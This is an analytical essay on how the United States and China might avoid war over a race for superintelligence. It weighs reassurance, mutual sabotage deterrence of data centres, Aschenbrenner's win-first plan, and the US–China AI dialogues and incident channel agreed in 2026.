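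A public promise is the simplest commitment, and breaking it damages a country's reputation. But an aggressive government that valued world domination far more than its reputation would break its word. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if their own country gained from it, and a dominant United States would have less reason to care what foreigners thought. Spending money to show good intentions would not help either, because an aggressive government would pay as much as a peaceful one, having even more to gain from avoiding an attack before it is ready.

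Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures that the United States could begin soon:

- AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.
- Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint.
- The Pentagon could let more members of Congress see its secret programmes for AI-designed weapons.
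- Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike.

Those who made these proposals acknowledge two weaknesses. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered only combat expected to last more than a week, but a first strike with new weapons might be over much sooner. New rules for AI-designed weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest's stronger mechanisms are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the hosts would destroy them if it attacked a rival. A government strong enough to crush its rivals might seize the chips, but it would have to do so before the hosts destroyed them. The United States could also rely on weapons that cannot fire until an enemy attacks. These would have to make up a large part of its arsenal, and both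 sides would try to fool the sensors that detect an attack. A missile that disables itself inside a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Important American systems could also shut down automatically if the United States struck first, though an enemy might fake evidence of a strike to trigger the shutdown. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures at present.

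They concede that no promise is likely to satisfy a rival that feels certain of being crushed. Restraint has a better chance when the rival is unsure. Suppose the Chinese government would lose 100 if the United States crushed it and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It attacks only if it puts the chance of being crushed above 20%. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 60% chance that the Americans would use it. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance of being crushed, so it attacks. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 45%, that chance would fall to 18% and China would not attack. Even a promise that China only half believed could therefore keep the peace, provided its government was close to undecided.

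### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead of reassurance. If one country builds superintelligence, its rivals may lose their independence if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project either way, through covert sabotage or, if that fails, open attack. A government that expects this has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already exists because large AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect.

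Some proposals aim to stabilise a stalemate in which rival governments could sabotage each other's AI data centres. Governments would agree not to fortify these sites, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defences left both superpowers open to attack. They would also make clear what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked a harmless one.

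The threat works only if a government can recognise a bid for dominance. Suppose its spies watch 200 large data centres, one of which is being used for such a bid. If they have a 90% chance of recognising that one and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Inspections could reduce false alarms, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could check a site without revealing its secrets. But inspections require cooperation of the kind that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

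It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage, because AI improves gradually, without an event as recognisable as a nuclear attack. Mueller notes that an explicit red line lets a rival go right up to it, but a rival may cross an unstated one by mistake. Rapid progress makes this problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that automated research might fit ten years of AI progress into one. At that pace, a government that took two months to notice would have missed 20 months' worth of progress.

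Sabotage could also lead to a wider war. Mueller points out that a country losing the race might accept damage to its own AI industry if the leader lost more, so a threat to retaliate in kind might not deter that country. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable but also makes sabotage more likely. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. If they weren't, the next step up would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

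Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so governments should prepare. Their theory describes that temptation convincingly. But mutual assured destruction became stable because each side knew roughly what weapons the other had and both were certain what a nuclear war would mean. Neither condition yet holds for AI.

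### Three ways to avert an attack

In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes how a government could prevent attacks on its own AI industry. It can protect its data centres, laboratories and staff, so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten retaliation, which may be cheaper because the United States and China already have powerful forces. Or it can reassure its rivals, for example by being open about its plans, so that they prefer peace.

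Each approach has drawbacks. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender left exposed. Threats work poorly against small attacks that nobody can trace. Reassurance is slow, because rivals judge a country by what it has done and notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

The approaches also conflict. A government that hardens its data centres against attack gives up the vulnerability that might have reassured its rivals and on which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends. Mueller therefore favours measures that do little harm to the other approaches, such as better tracing of attacks and spare capacity that makes any one site less important. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. That would cost nothing, but AI companies, which need to attract investors, have more influence over such talk than the American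 government does.

### Winning first

Aschenbrenner thinks the safest course is for a coalition of democracies to lead by about two years. It would then have time to spend six months making its AI safe, whereas with a two-month lead it would have to rush. Once China could see that it had lost, the coalition would offer not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. He compares this to the bargain in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology and they agreed not to build bombs.

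The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly bound countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, helped to write the treaty and kept thousands of warheads, so it did not have to accept inferiority. The American lead in AI, which has averaged seven months, would also have to more than triple.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States either to frighten China into accepting its terms or to disarm it without intolerable losses. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in America too. The plan also depends on the American government using its lead to make AI safe, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares about this. They doubt that China is racing at all, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. Aschenbrenner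 argues that China will compete in earnest once its leaders understand what is at stake, so the United States cannot safely wait.

Eric Drexler, who writes the newsletter AI Prospects, doubts that any government can be sure of winning and warns that such confidence could be dangerous. When one side becomes sure of victory, the other has the most reason to do something desperate. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal at that same moment. He hopes the offer would prevent a last-minute attack, but it would work only if China believed that a dominant America would keep its word, and Patell and Guest think such a promise is very difficult to make credible.

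Drexler suggests that rivals could keep competing for now while working together on verification, then turn to defensive weapons once AI lets them build enough to make attack hopeless. He expects secure software to come first, then better verification, then much greater production, and defences on that scale last. If this order is right, the rivals would have to get through the most dangerous years before the defences were ready. Joint work on verification would still be useful, since it would require little of them and most of the other proposals depend on it.

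### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue, even though President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. American and Chinese officials had also discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi urged keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

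Before the leaders met, American officials announced plans for a channel to report AI incidents, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). On 25 September the White House said that the United States and China had set up a regular dialogue and would create the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides were due to meet again by November.

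The Americans call their talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese call them the "AI Dialogue". Both names refer to AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and says "super intelligence" instead. Both governments say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, which doesn't commit either of them to any limit.

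More ambitiously, the United States and China could extend their November 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons by requiring humans to take part in every military decision made with AI. The two governments would need to put this promise in writing so that either could point to an agreed text if the other broke it.

The incident channel may prove useful sooner. A government whose data centres suddenly failed could use it to ask its rival for an explanation before retaliating. The two countries agreed to the channel without first needing a scare like the Cuban missile crisis, but it will help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to its defence minister.
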